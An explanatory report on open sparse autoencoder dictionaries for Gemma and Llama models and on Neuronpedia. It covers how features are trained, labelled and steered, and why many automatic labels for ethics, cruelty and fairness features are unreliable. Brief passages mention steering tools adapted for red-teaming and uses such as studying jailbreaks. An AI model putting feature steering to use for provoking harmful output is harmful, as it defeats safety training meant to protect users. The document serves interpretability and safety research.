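# Ethics and harm features in open sparse autoencoder suites for Gemma and Llama models

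## What the open dictionaries are and how they are read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few parts chosen from many thousands. The full set of parts is called the dictionary, and each part is called a feature. Nobody specifies the features in advance, but people who examine a trained dictionary find many that match something they can name, such as idioms or computer code, and some that appear to match moral concepts such as cruelty, fairness or wrongdoing.

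Training dictionaries for a modern model takes a lot of computing power, and at first large companies did most of it on their own models. From 2024 on, Google DeepMind, the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, the company Goodfire and several individual researchers released free dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run.

Anthropic and OpenAI have trained larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Anthropic has published a list of safety-relevant features from its own. Because both models are closed, outsiders cannot see which features new text activates or switch a feature on to see what happens, so they have to rely on the published examples. With a Gemma or Llama dictionary, anyone with a suitable computer can test a claim about a "cruelty feature" directly.

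### The residual stream and the sum of features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer makes its additions through two sublayers, attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, which works on each token's vector separately.

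*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. A single sublayer contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so a dictionary can reconstruct one sublayer's output fairly badly with little effect on the model's predictions. Even small errors in reconstructing the residual stream itself make those predictions noticeably worse. The residual stream is also a good place to look for broad concepts, because all the information later layers receive about the text passes through it.

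The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so the concepts have to share them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions behind this explanation: each concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength, and only a few concepts are present at any one time. The paper also mentions counterexamples from other researchers, so this account is an approximation, but every dictionary below relies on it.

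Write h for the residual stream vector at some layer, on some token. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, a fixed vector of length 1. The number fᵢ(h) is the strength of feature i on this token, which is never negative and nearly always zero. The vector b is a constant offset. To get the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds another constant vector, and applies a rule that sets most of the results to zero. Training adjusts these numbers to make the squared difference between h and its reconstruction small while keeping few features active.

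Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to use. Most people call both "features", which is convenient but makes it easy to confuse "this dictionary has an entry that responds to cruelty" with "this model has a concept of cruelty". The second claim needs more evidence than the first.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and a dictionary has three features:

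- "cruelty", with direction (1, 0)
- "animals", with direction (0, 1)
- "contract law", with direction (−0.6, −0.8)

Let the offset b be (0.5, 0.2). To encode a token, subtract b, take the dot product with each direction, and replace negative results by zero. Suppose that on the word "kicked", in "he kicked the dog", the model's vector is (2.5, 1.2). Subtracting b leaves (2.0, 1.0). The dot products are 2.0 for cruelty, 1.0 for animals and −2.0 for contract law, which becomes zero. The reconstruction is

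2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1) + 0 × (−0.6, −0.8) + (0.5, 0.2) = (2.5, 1.2)

which is exact. On the word "lessee" in a lease, let the vector be (−0.7, −1.4). The same steps give zero for cruelty, zero for animals and 2.0 for contract law, and again the reconstruction is exact.

So two numbers can hold three concepts, provided that concepts that interfere with each other do not occur together. If a text about a contract to torture someone put both cruelty and contract law at a true strength of 2.0, the vector minus the offset would be (0.8, −1.6), and the encoder would read each concept at only 0.8. Real models have thousands of numbers per token, so the interference is milder, but it is of the same kind and is why the method needs concepts to be sparse.

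### Which features stay active

JumpReLU, the rule in Google DeepMind's suites, gives each feature its own threshold, which is adjusted during training. A strength above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. In the toy dictionary, the vector for "dog" is (0.8, 1.9), and subtracting b leaves 0.3 for cruelty and 1.7 for animals. With a threshold of 0.5, cruelty becomes zero, the reconstruction is (0.5, 1.9), and the squared error is 0.09. Training also adds a fixed penalty λ for every active feature, so dropping cruelty lowers the total loss if λ is larger than 0.09. Because the count of active features changes in jumps, ordinary gradient training doesn't work on it, so Lieberum and colleagues approximate the gradients for the thresholds. The number of active features can differ from token to token, which seems sensible, since some words carry more information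 than others.

TopK, the rule that He and colleagues used for training, ranks the features by strength and keeps the K strongest. On the word "kicked" with K = 1, it keeps the cruelty feature at 2.0 and drops the animals feature at 1.0 only because it is weaker, which gives a squared error of 1.0. To avoid this in use, He and colleagues replace the ranking with a threshold once training is finished, set so that K features are active on average, and their finished dictionaries behave like JumpReLU ones. They also start training with many features active and reduce the number to K over the first tenth of the run, because with a fixed K some features stayed inactive until halfway through. Compared with the older method, which penalises the sum of the strengths, TopK cut the number of active features from about 150 to about 50 with no loss in reconstruction quality.

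The choice of rule seems to matter little for reading the features. Lieberum and colleagues report a study in which human raters judged features from three kinds of dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, including JumpReLU and TopK, and found them about equally interpretable. Lieberum and colleagues also say that there is no agreed measure of how good a dictionary is.

Width, the number of features in a dictionary, matters more. When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature from the narrow one often splits into several specialised ones. A dictionary with 16,000 features may have one for cruelty, while one with a million may have separate features for, say, torture scenes, bullying and neglected animals. This splitting is a way to discover new features, according to He and colleagues. Lieberum and colleagues are more guarded: because training favours few active features,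 a wide dictionary may instead use its extra features for frequent combinations of concepts it already had. "The cruelty feature of Gemma 2" is therefore not well defined unless the layer and the dictionary are specified.

### The published suites

Besides Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, three sets of dictionaries matter for the cases that follow. Goodfire released one dictionary for each of two Llama chat models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Andy Arditi published several for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model as part of his work in Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers. They are on Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse, search and steer the features of released dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Google DeepMind's work to the Gemma 3 models. The only dictionaries for Gemma 4 so far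 come from outside Google, chiefly from David Chanin, who published *Gemma 4 SAEs* in June 2026.

In the table, "base" means a model that only predicts text, and "chat" a model with further training to follow instructions and converse.

| Suite | Date | Model | Layers | Widths | Training text | Base or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All of 2B and 9B; 10, 22, 34 of 27B | 16K to 1M | Like Gemma 1's pretraining text | Base; also 9B chat at layers 9, 20, 31 |
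| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama | Base |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | Not stated | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chat |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | About 65K | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chat |
| Arditi, on Neuronpedia | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | 131K | About 70% the Pile, 30% chat, a little harmful advice and insecure code | Chat |
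| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | Like Gemma 3's pretraining text; conversations for the chat versions | Both |
| Gemma 4 SAEs, Chanin | June 2026 | Gemma 4, including E2B, E4B, 31B | Selected | 65K, 131K | The Pile (E4B) | Base |

SlimPajama and the Pile are large public collections of web pages, books, code and papers. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The widths are rounded, so Llama Scope's "128K" and Gemma Scope's "131K" both stand for 131,072.

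Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, announced on 31 July 2024, reports more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million features, and notes that many of the features probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues released most dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. The common widths are 16K and 65K for the 2B model and 16K and 131K for the 9B model. Both models also have million-feature dictionaries, but only at three layers each. The dictionaries for the 27B model come in one width, 131K.

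Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. The positions are the residual stream, the output of the attention sublayer, the output of the MLP, and the MLP as a whole. For the MLP as a whole, He and colleagues trained a transcoder, which is closely related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The residual stream has 64 of the dictionaries.

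Goodfire removed "toxic features" from the dictionaries *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* and *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* before publishing them, according to their model cards. Safety researchers who want those features have to contact the company. Neither card gives the criterion for "toxic" or the number of features removed, so failing to find a feature for, say, racial abuse in these dictionaries is hardly evidence about Llama. The 70B card also omits the dictionary's width, but feature numbers on Neuronpedia reach at least 65,373.

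The chat dictionaries in these suites were trained on different kinds of text. For the Gemma 2 9B chat dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues took the same web-type documents as before and wrapped each one in conversation formatting, so the chat model was not reading real conversations. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and continued training the base dictionaries on the result. Goodfire used conversations from the start. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which describes an earlier dictionary for Llama 3 8B, reports that training on ordinary web text gave interesting features that worked less well for chat. The company guesses that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour are active on the special markers between the user's turn and the assistant's, which web text lacks.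 Separate experiments test whether base dictionaries still work for chat models.

Training text also limits what a dictionary can contain. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 Gemma Scope features by similarity. Many of them concern programming, probably because of the share of code in the training text, and this leaves fewer features for moral concepts.

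*Gemma Scope 2*, Google's model card for the Gemma 3 4B chat dictionaries, recommends that most users choose the residual stream dictionaries at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, with a width of 64K or 256K and about 30 to 60 active features per token. Google DeepMind announced the suite on 19 December 2025 and hopes researchers will use it to study problems including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), hallucinations and sycophancy (Google DeepMind, 2025).

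### Gemma 4 and newer Llama models

Google DeepMind had not extended its suite to Gemma 4 as of July 2026, when its *Gemma Scope* page still presented the Gemma 3 dictionaries as the latest. Chanin's release partly covers Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page shows a dictionary of about 65,000 features at layer 17 of that small model, and Gemma-4-31B has one of 131,000 features at layer 30.

Others have shared more dictionaries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of the E2B base model, with 49,152 features per layer, and uses TopK with K = 100. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* has the same width but uses JumpReLU and covers the chat model. Its maker publishes the dictionary for each layer when training finishes. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, Tawfeek (2026) retrained Chanin's three E4B dictionaries for the chat model because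 the originals rebuilt its activations very badly. Tawfeek used about 25 million tokens per layer, compared with the billion used for the originals.

These releases are not yet much use for finding moral concepts. Tawfeek had not generated labels at the time of release. The Neuronpedia page for feature 131,024 of the Gemma-4-31B dictionary shows "No Explanations Found" in place of a label, and the site had not enabled users to search Chanin's release by running text through the model. A person can still generate labels one by one, or download the dictionary and do the work locally. The published cases all concern Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

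Neuronpedia's 2026 catalogue already includes Gemma 4, but its newest Llama model is Llama 3.3. Dictionaries for older Llama versions include EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, another set for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text, and *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)*, which covers every layer of a small chat model with 32,768 features per layer.

### How a feature gets its label

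Training produces directions and thresholds but no names for the features. Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, let alone 30 million, so researchers have another language model write a short description of each one, called an automatic label.

Labelling starts with running a sample of text through the model and the dictionary and recording where each feature is active. For Goodfire's 70B dictionary, the Neuronpedia sample consists of 10,000 conversation excerpts of 128 tokens each. This total of 1.28 million tokens is small for studying rare concepts, because a feature with an activation density of one token in a million will be active only about once. The labelling model is then given selected passages where the feature is active and asked what they have in common.

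Methods differ in what the labelling model is given. The oldest widely used method comes from OpenAI. Neuronpedia's adapted version, *oai_token-act-pair*, pairs each token of a passage with the feature's strength on that token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead marks the words on which the feature activates strongly. Its examples include passages with "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" marked, and a handful of these should be enough for a labelling model to answer "idioms". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* provides 24 tokens around the point of greatest strength, the token at that point, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. A newer variant, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives fewer instructions and relies more on the labelling model's intelligence. Goodfire sampled passages from the whole range of strengths, not only the top, before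 asking Claude what they had in common.

Some groups then score the labels. McDougall and colleagues give a model the label and a shuffled list of passages and ask which ones activate the feature. Goodfire asks the model to choose between an activating passage and a distractor. It also runs a harder test, in which it looks up the ten labels most similar in meaning and asks the model to find the one true example among three distractors. The harder test matters for ethics features because they tend to come in groups with similar meanings. A label such as "violence" might pass the easier test without making clear whether the feature concerns war reporting, threats or crime fiction.

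### Label, texts and effect on output

A feature's page on Neuronpedia gives three kinds of evidence about what the feature means: its label, the texts on which it is most active, and its effect on the model's output. For the last of these, the page lists the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. With some more work, readers can also test the effect by changing the feature while the model is running.

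The label is the weakest of them because it is a summary of the activating texts and sometimes of the output tokens the feature favours. A reader could get the same information from the texts and tokens directly, and the summary may omit some of it or add something that isn't there. Feature 65,279 of Goodfire's 70B dictionary has the label "running large models" on Neuronpedia, but the output tokens it promotes most are " models", " model" and the Chinese word for "model". None of these refers to running or to size. The activating texts may justify the longer phrase, but a person who searched for "large" and counted this feature as a hit would be relying on the labelling model's choice of words.

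Labels also depend on the model and method used to write them. Feature 33,948 of the same dictionary has two labels on Neuronpedia. One, from a small Gemini model, is "how questions". The other, from GPT-5 with a different method, describes questions asking for an explanation of how something works. The two are similar, though "how are you?" fits only the first. With moral vocabulary, a similar difference in wording can change the subject. "Harm", "descriptions of injury" and "condemnation of violence" could all be reasonable labels for the same dozen passages. Labels change over time, too. In late 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many of the Gemma Scope labels with ones from a newer method, so anyone repeating an older keyword search may get a different list of features even though the dictionary hasn't changed.

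A more troubling weakness is that labelling can fail on the most influential features. Goodfire found that many of these are active on punctuation, special markers and other turning points in a response. When Claude labelled them from the passages, it tended to describe them as features about commas or markers and missed the information about the context that the model stores at those positions. If the feature that represents a request as harmful is active on the marker before a chat model's reply, a search of the labels for "harmful" may well miss it.

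A good score does not fix this, because it measures how well the label predicts where the feature is active and doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this point in its title. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its input text still has regularities, and a dictionary can presumably pick up some of them. If these features can score as well as those of a trained model, a "fairness" label could score well even if the model has no concept of fairness.

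Reading the activating texts is better than relying on the label, because the reader can see what the label left out. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement presented its idiom feature this way, showing it active on "hot" in a sentence about selling like hot cakes and on "nail" in one about hitting the nail on the head. But feature pages usually list the strongest activations first, and a feature that activates most strongly on texts about torture may activate a third as strongly on texts about dentistry. It also helps to look at weak activations and at texts on the same topic that do not activate the feature. Even a perfect record of when a feature is active does not show how the model uses it.

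There are two ways to measure a feature's effect on the model's output, and the one that takes less compute is the direct logit effect. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a vector for that token (leaving aside some rescaling). Taking the same dot products with a feature's decoder direction, dᵢ, shows which tokens' scores the feature raises or lowers. This skips all the layers between the feature and the output, so it is most informative for features near the end of the model and reveals little about those in the middle, which affect the output mostly through the computations of later layers.

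The more demanding method is steering, which means changing the feature's strength during a run and watching what the model writes. The dictionary's reconstruction is never perfect, so the procedure Goodfire describes keeps track of the error, which is the true vector minus the reconstruction. One changes the strength of the chosen feature, reconstructs the vector, adds the original error back, and runs the remaining layers on the result. In the toy model, the vector on "dog" was (0.8, 1.9), the reconstruction (0.5, 1.9) and the error (0.3, 0). Raising cruelty from 0 to 2.0 changes the reconstruction to (2.5, 1.9), and adding the error back gives (2.8, 1.9). The net change is two units in the cruelty direction. If the model then begins to write cruel things, the direction has a causal role in producing them, which reading alone could not establish.

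Suppose a feature is most active on accounts of people mistreating prisoners, and its label is "cruelty". Steering with it might make the model cruel, but it might also make the model bring up prisons, denounce cruelty, or produce the same text as before. A reader can't tell which would happen from the label and the accounts alone.

Goodfire reports that some features are easy to steer with, while others that look very similar have little or no effect. It conjectures that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so a dictionary at one layer captures only part of the concept and later layers supply the rest unchanged. It also found "echo" features, which are groups of features that are active on similar inputs. Turning up one feature in a group was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required turning down more than one. So if a researcher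 switches off a single harm feature and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or similar features may still be producing the behaviour.

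## Searching for moral and harm features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is free, runs in a browser and hosts most of the suites described above, so people looking for a cruelty or fairness feature in Gemma or Llama are likely to start there. There are few alternatives. Google's PAIR research group made its map of Gemma Scope features searchable, but Goodfire had retired its interface for exploring Llama 3 by February 2026.

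### The site and its tools

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It became a service for interpretability researchers in early 2024, according to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), which announced the release of its code. Decode Research builds and operates the site, with Ashgro Inc. as fiscal sponsor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters. In March 2025, Lin counted 11 models, more than 50 million labels and more than 3 billion recorded activations on the site. By late 2026, it listed about 40 models.

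Neuronpedia's label search compares the meaning of the query with the meaning of the stored labels, so a query for "cruelty" can also turn up a feature labelled "brutal". It can only find concepts that a labelling model has described. Users can search everything at once or only one release, model or dictionary. Some labels distinguish condemning harm from depicting it. One Llama feature has a label about condemning sexual assault and violence, and another has a label about moral judgment or hypocrisy in political discourse.

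Users can also search Neuronpedia by text, which doesn't depend on the feature labels. Neuronpedia runs a passage through the model and lists the most active features, which users can sort by token or filter by layer. In the documentation's example, which uses a sentence about *Great Expectations*, sorting by the two words of the title puts a feature for the word "Great" first. Someone interested in cruelty could enter "he kicked the dog for fun" and sort by "kicked", but would probably also get features for dogs, feet and the past tense along with any moral ones. Running "he walked the dog for fun" too, and removing the features that appear in both lists, would eliminate many of the unrelated features.

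According to *SAE Features* in Neuronpedia's documentation, visitors to a feature's page can enter text to see where the feature is active, vote on its label, write a better one, comment, or add the feature to a list that others can open. They can also request a new automatic label. The page for one Llama Scope feature has menus for the labelling method and the labelling model (set to Claude 4.5 Haiku), and a "Generate" button. The steering tool works on chat models too, and has settings for strength, temperature (how random the output is) and random seed. Lin reports that a few changes to the tool were enough to make a prototype for red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour), and that the prototype could easily have been extended to topics like deception and violence.

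For larger jobs, a program can fetch the same data through an API. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* also offers complete downloads of some dictionaries and provides others on request, usually within 48 hours.

### Two features with the same label

Feature 3,614 in the 16K dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B is labeled "concepts related to ethics and moral values". Feature 127,109 in the 131K dictionary for layer 17 of the Llama 3.1 8B base model has the same label. GPT-4o mini wrote both labels using the same method.

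The two features have very different direct logit effects. The ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists as most promoted by the Gemma feature are all forms of "moral" or "ethics", including "moral" at 1.14, "ethics" at 0.98 and "morality" at 0.94. The Llama feature's list starts with "ummer" at 0.07, followed by "abort" and "idle" at 0.06 and "Greens" and "speech" at 0.05. This list as a whole has no theme, though "abort" and the tenth token, "knowingly", can be loosely connected with ethics.

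The Gemma feature's 1.14 and the Llama feature's 0.07 are not directly comparable, because they depend on the lengths of each model's token vectors and on the rescaling before the output. It is safer to compare each feature's increases with its own decreases. The Gemma feature raises its top token by 1.14 and lowers its bottom token by 0.55. The Llama feature raises its top token by 0.07 and lowers its bottom token by the same amount, and a direction unrelated to any particular token would also produce roughly equal extremes.

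Chance alone could produce numbers of this size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given token vector is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Llama has about 128,000 tokens, and the largest of that many random cosines would be around 4.5 times the typical one, or about 0.07. The cosine equals the logit effect only if the token vectors have a length of about 1, so the match with the Llama feature is only suggestive.

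A feature's top tokens can be informative even when their values are small. Feature 93,593 in Arditi's layer 15 dictionary for the Llama chat model has the label "brutal", and its top token on Neuronpedia reaches only 0.08. But the top ten include "ruthless", "brutal", "ruth" and "brutality", and those four would almost never come up by chance out of 128,000 tokens. In the same 131K set as the Llama ethics feature, Neuronpedia labels feature 5,494 at layer 22 "concepts related to morality and ethical reasoning", and its top token is "Kant" at 0.08. Most of the other tokens look like noise, but they include "179" and "178". Llama's tokeniser splits a year such as 1785 into "178" and "5", and Kant published his main works on ethics in the 1780s and 1790s. The feature is probably about Kant or his period, which would make it much narrower than its label. So the small values for feature 127,109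 are much less of a problem than the fact that its top tokens have nothing in common.

The Llama feature may work through later layers, which the direct logit effect leaves out. But depth alone doesn't explain the contrast, because both features sit a little past the middle of their models, with 12 of Gemma's 26 layers and 14 of Llama's 32 remaining. A fairness feature just one layer later in Llama, described below, has a clear token list.

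The activation densities are 0.281% for Gemma and 0.042% for Llama. If Neuronpedia measured them on the samples its pages describe, the Gemma feature was active on about 13,000 of 4.7 million tokens and the Llama feature on about 1,300 of 3.1 million. These densities are weak evidence about how much either model represents ethics. The Llama dictionary has eight times as many features, which should make each one narrower, and Neuronpedia sampled the Pile for one model and SlimPajama for the other.

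The shared label shows that GPT-4o mini gave the same description to two sets of passages. Its method leaves out the promoted tokens, so the contrast between the two lists of those tokens could not have influenced the label. Both labels may accurately describe when the features are active. A reader could test the Llama feature by running a page of moral philosophy and a page of tax advice through the model to see whether the feature distinguishes them, then steering with it to see whether the output turns to ethics.

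### Cruelty, wrongdoing, fairness and injustice

Neuronpedia has many more pages with moral labels. The table lists eleven of them, each with a shortened label and three of its ten most promoted tokens. "Chat" marks the dictionaries for Gemma's chat model, and the others are for base models.

| Model and layer | Feature | Automatic label | Promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 1 | 5,644 | wrongdoing and related judgments | wrong 2.45, errado 1.19, wrongly 0.95 | 0.076% |
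| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 11,749 | justice and injustice | justice 1.46, injustice 1.03, justicia 1.01 | 0.330% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 17 | 10,961 | "cruelty" or "harshness" | propOrder 0.79, Cr 0.77, Cru 0.66 | 0.159% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 19 | 5,687 | equity and justice, particularly race | fairness 1.80, unfair 1.70, injustice 1.49 | 0.563% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, 9 | 45,063 | ruthlessness or cruelty | ruthless 0.99, cruel 0.90, merciless 0.78 | 0.015% |
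| Gemma 2 9B chat, 20 | 13,535 | fairness and justice | unfair 0.96, fairness 0.88, injustice 0.80 | 0.260% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | 27,967 | fairness and injustice in society | fairness 0.48, unfair 0.40, injustice 0.35 | 0.297% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20 | 11,388 | moral and ethical dilemmas | personally 0.20, I 0.17, Should 0.15 | 0.319% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 22,284 | violence and brutality | dec 0.25, dissect 0.24, mutil 0.19 | 0.223% |
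| Llama 3.1 8B, 29 | 2,520 | mistreatment or unfair treatment | resses 0.30, reatment 0.29, ubishi 0.27 | 0.008% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | 1,801 | morality and ethical considerations | width 0.45, wide 0.42, wealth 0.40 | 0.252% |

The search gave its clearest results for fairness. On Neuronpedia, the Gemma feature at layer 19 and the Llama feature at layer 18 have the same top three promoted tokens, "fairness", "fair" and "unfair", in the same order, although different teams trained the two dictionaries, for different companies' models. Both top tens include "unfair" and "injustice", which have little to do with other meanings of "fair", as in a book fair or fair weather. Neuronpedia also shows that the Gemma feature at layer 14 promotes the word for "justice" in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, so that feature is at least not tied to the spelling of one language. None of the promoted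 tokens at layer 19 supports the part of the label about race and discrimination. That part may come from the passages, or GPT-4o mini may have given too much weight to a few of them.

The Gemma wrongdoing feature looks like a feature for the word "wrong", to which the labelling model added a moral meaning. On Neuronpedia, six of its ten top tokens are "wrong" with different capitals and spacing. The list also contains "errado", which is Portuguese for "mistaken", and "sbag", the start of the Italian word for the same thing. Both translations fit a wrong answer or a wrong turning better than a wrong done to somebody. The feature is also at layer 1, where the model has had little chance to use context to distinguish these meanings.

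The label "cruelty" fails even more clearly in one dictionary but fits in another. The promoted tokens for feature 10,961 on Neuronpedia include "Cr", "CR", "cref", "Cri", "craw" and "Cru", with no whole word about cruelty among them. The feature most likely responds to words that begin with "cr", and the passages that GPT-4o mini read happened to contain "cruel" or "cruelty". The live test on the feature's page would settle this quickly, since a spelling feature should respond to "crane" and ignore "vicious". The Gemma chat feature 45,063, by contrast, promotes "ruthless", "cruel", "brutal" and "merciless", which are related in meaning but not in spelling. Neuronpedia has two labels for this feature, from different labelling models and methods, and they agree.

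Two of the Llama features have the same problem with spelling. Feature 2,520 promotes word endings. Its list on Neuronpedia includes "reatment", "aken", "rial" and "resses", which complete "mistreatment", "mistaken", "mistrial" and "mistresses", and "ubishi", which completes "Mitsubishi". The feature seems to help finish words that begin with "mist" or similar letters, and its label describes one of the possible results. Feature 1,801 is at Llama's last layer, where the direct logit effect is most reliable. Neuronpedia shows that it promotes "width", "wide", "wealth", "weakness" and "weekly", and lowers abbreviations that begin with a capital W. This has no clear connection to morality, though the passages may often have led up to the word "wrong".

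The remaining two Llama features involve something moral or harmful, but it differs from their labels. On Neuronpedia, the dilemmas feature promotes "personally", "I", "balance" and "Should", along with some garbled characters that decode to the Japanese word for "ought". People use these words to give opinions about what to do, including on non-moral questions such as which chess move to make. Neuronpedia also shows that the violence feature promotes "dissect", "hacked" and "mutil", plus "viv" and "scal", which may be the beginnings of "vivisection" and "scalp", and that it suppresses "dangerous" and "menacing". Cutting up bodies would be a better label for this feature than violence in general.

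Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who also helped to direct Neuronpedia, trained an older dictionary for the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave feature 297 in this dictionary the elaborate label "ethical considerations and moral philosophy in economic contexts". The feature is active on about one token in 300, which seems a lot for such a specialised subject, and Neuronpedia lists "ones", "it" and "done" among the tokens it promotes.

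When a feature's page has several labels, they are easy to compare. All three Neuronpedia labels for the Gemma chat fairness feature, 13,535, mention justice along with fairness or equity. For feature 424 at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, one label is about political authority, another is about whatever follows the word "the", and the third is about German and Danish duchies. Probably the passages that activated it most strongly were about Schleswig-Holstein and each labelling model described a different aspect of them. Agreement between labels is weaker evidence than disagreement, because labelling models given similar passages can all make the same mistake.

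These pages came up in searches for moral words, so the share with bad labels doesn't show how common bad labels are in general. But the problem isn't limited to moral vocabulary. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. A person can't tell from a moral label alone whether it is reliable.

Some Neuronpedia labels don't describe the feature. For example, in a list of recent labels, the one for feature 261,824 of a Gemma 3 27B dictionary consists of the labelling model's working notes, including a reminder to write between 3 and 20 words.

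### How much of the exploration is human

According to Lin, GPT-4 wrote the site's first explanations, and they weren't very good, so Neuronpedia asked people for help through an online role-playing game. Players explained what a neuron responded to and checked one another's explanations. Lin reports more than 10,000 explanations from users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. An earlier progress update by Lin on the Manifund funding page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* lists about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications. The two counts may differ in what they include. Most of this work concerned GPT-2 Small, and even the higher count is only 0.04% of 50 million labels.

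Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on researchers. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes the site's new purpose as hosting models, feature pages, visualisations and tools for people who work with sparse autoencoders. By then the site was adding dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of features, far more than players could have described.

The ethics pages show almost no sign of human activity. Sixteen of the feature pages described so far have a stored record of comments and lists: the two with identical labels, the eleven in the table, and those for Kant, "brutal" and economic ethics. When stored in 2025 and 2026, none of the sixteen appeared in a list or had any comments, so the cruelty feature's page, for example, had no comment noting that the feature promotes "Cr". Fifteen have a label with the note "Triggered by @bot", and none has a label that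 a person evidently wrote. The additional labels on the two Gemma chat pages also come from language models.

People may still have studied the fairness features without leaving a public trace, because the privacy policy states that other visitors cannot browse a user's searches and steering runs unless the user shares the link. Traffic figures suggest that such visitors are few. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked the site at about 1.17 million worldwide in April 2026, with an average of 2.06 pages and 49 seconds per visit. The Alignment Forum, also a specialist site, ranked at about 310,000. These estimates presumably exclude researchers who fetch data by program.

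Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations" on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026. These belong to a collection of 8.6 million individual neurons rather than dictionary features. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* credits them to community researchers, but there are so many that language models must have written nearly all of them. Labels for moral features in the Gemma and Llama dictionaries therefore also seem to come mainly from models, while some readers keep their conclusions to themselves or publish them elsewhere.

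### Mining the labels in bulk

Researchers who need hundreds of safety features automate the search instead of reading each page. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use a language model to read the labels. This is a step in SAILS, their method for training base models to refuse harmful requests. SAILS builds on LoRA, an efficient form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some layers. Ordinary LoRA has to learn which directions in the residual stream are useful, whereas SAILS starts it with the decoder directions of features that seem to concern safety.

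To find them, Wang and colleagues run safe and unsafe responses through the model and compute, for each feature i,

Δᵢ = | mean strength on safe responses − mean strength on unsafe responses |

A feature that averages 0.2 on safe responses and 1.1 on unsafe ones has a Δ of 0.9. The method keeps the features with the largest values, reduces their decoder directions to a smaller set that preserves 80% of the variation, and starts the LoRA training from that set. The paper's settings include a "top feature percentage" of 30%. If this means 30% of a 16K dictionary, it selects about 4,900 features per layer, which is surely more than the number related to safety in any ordinary sense.

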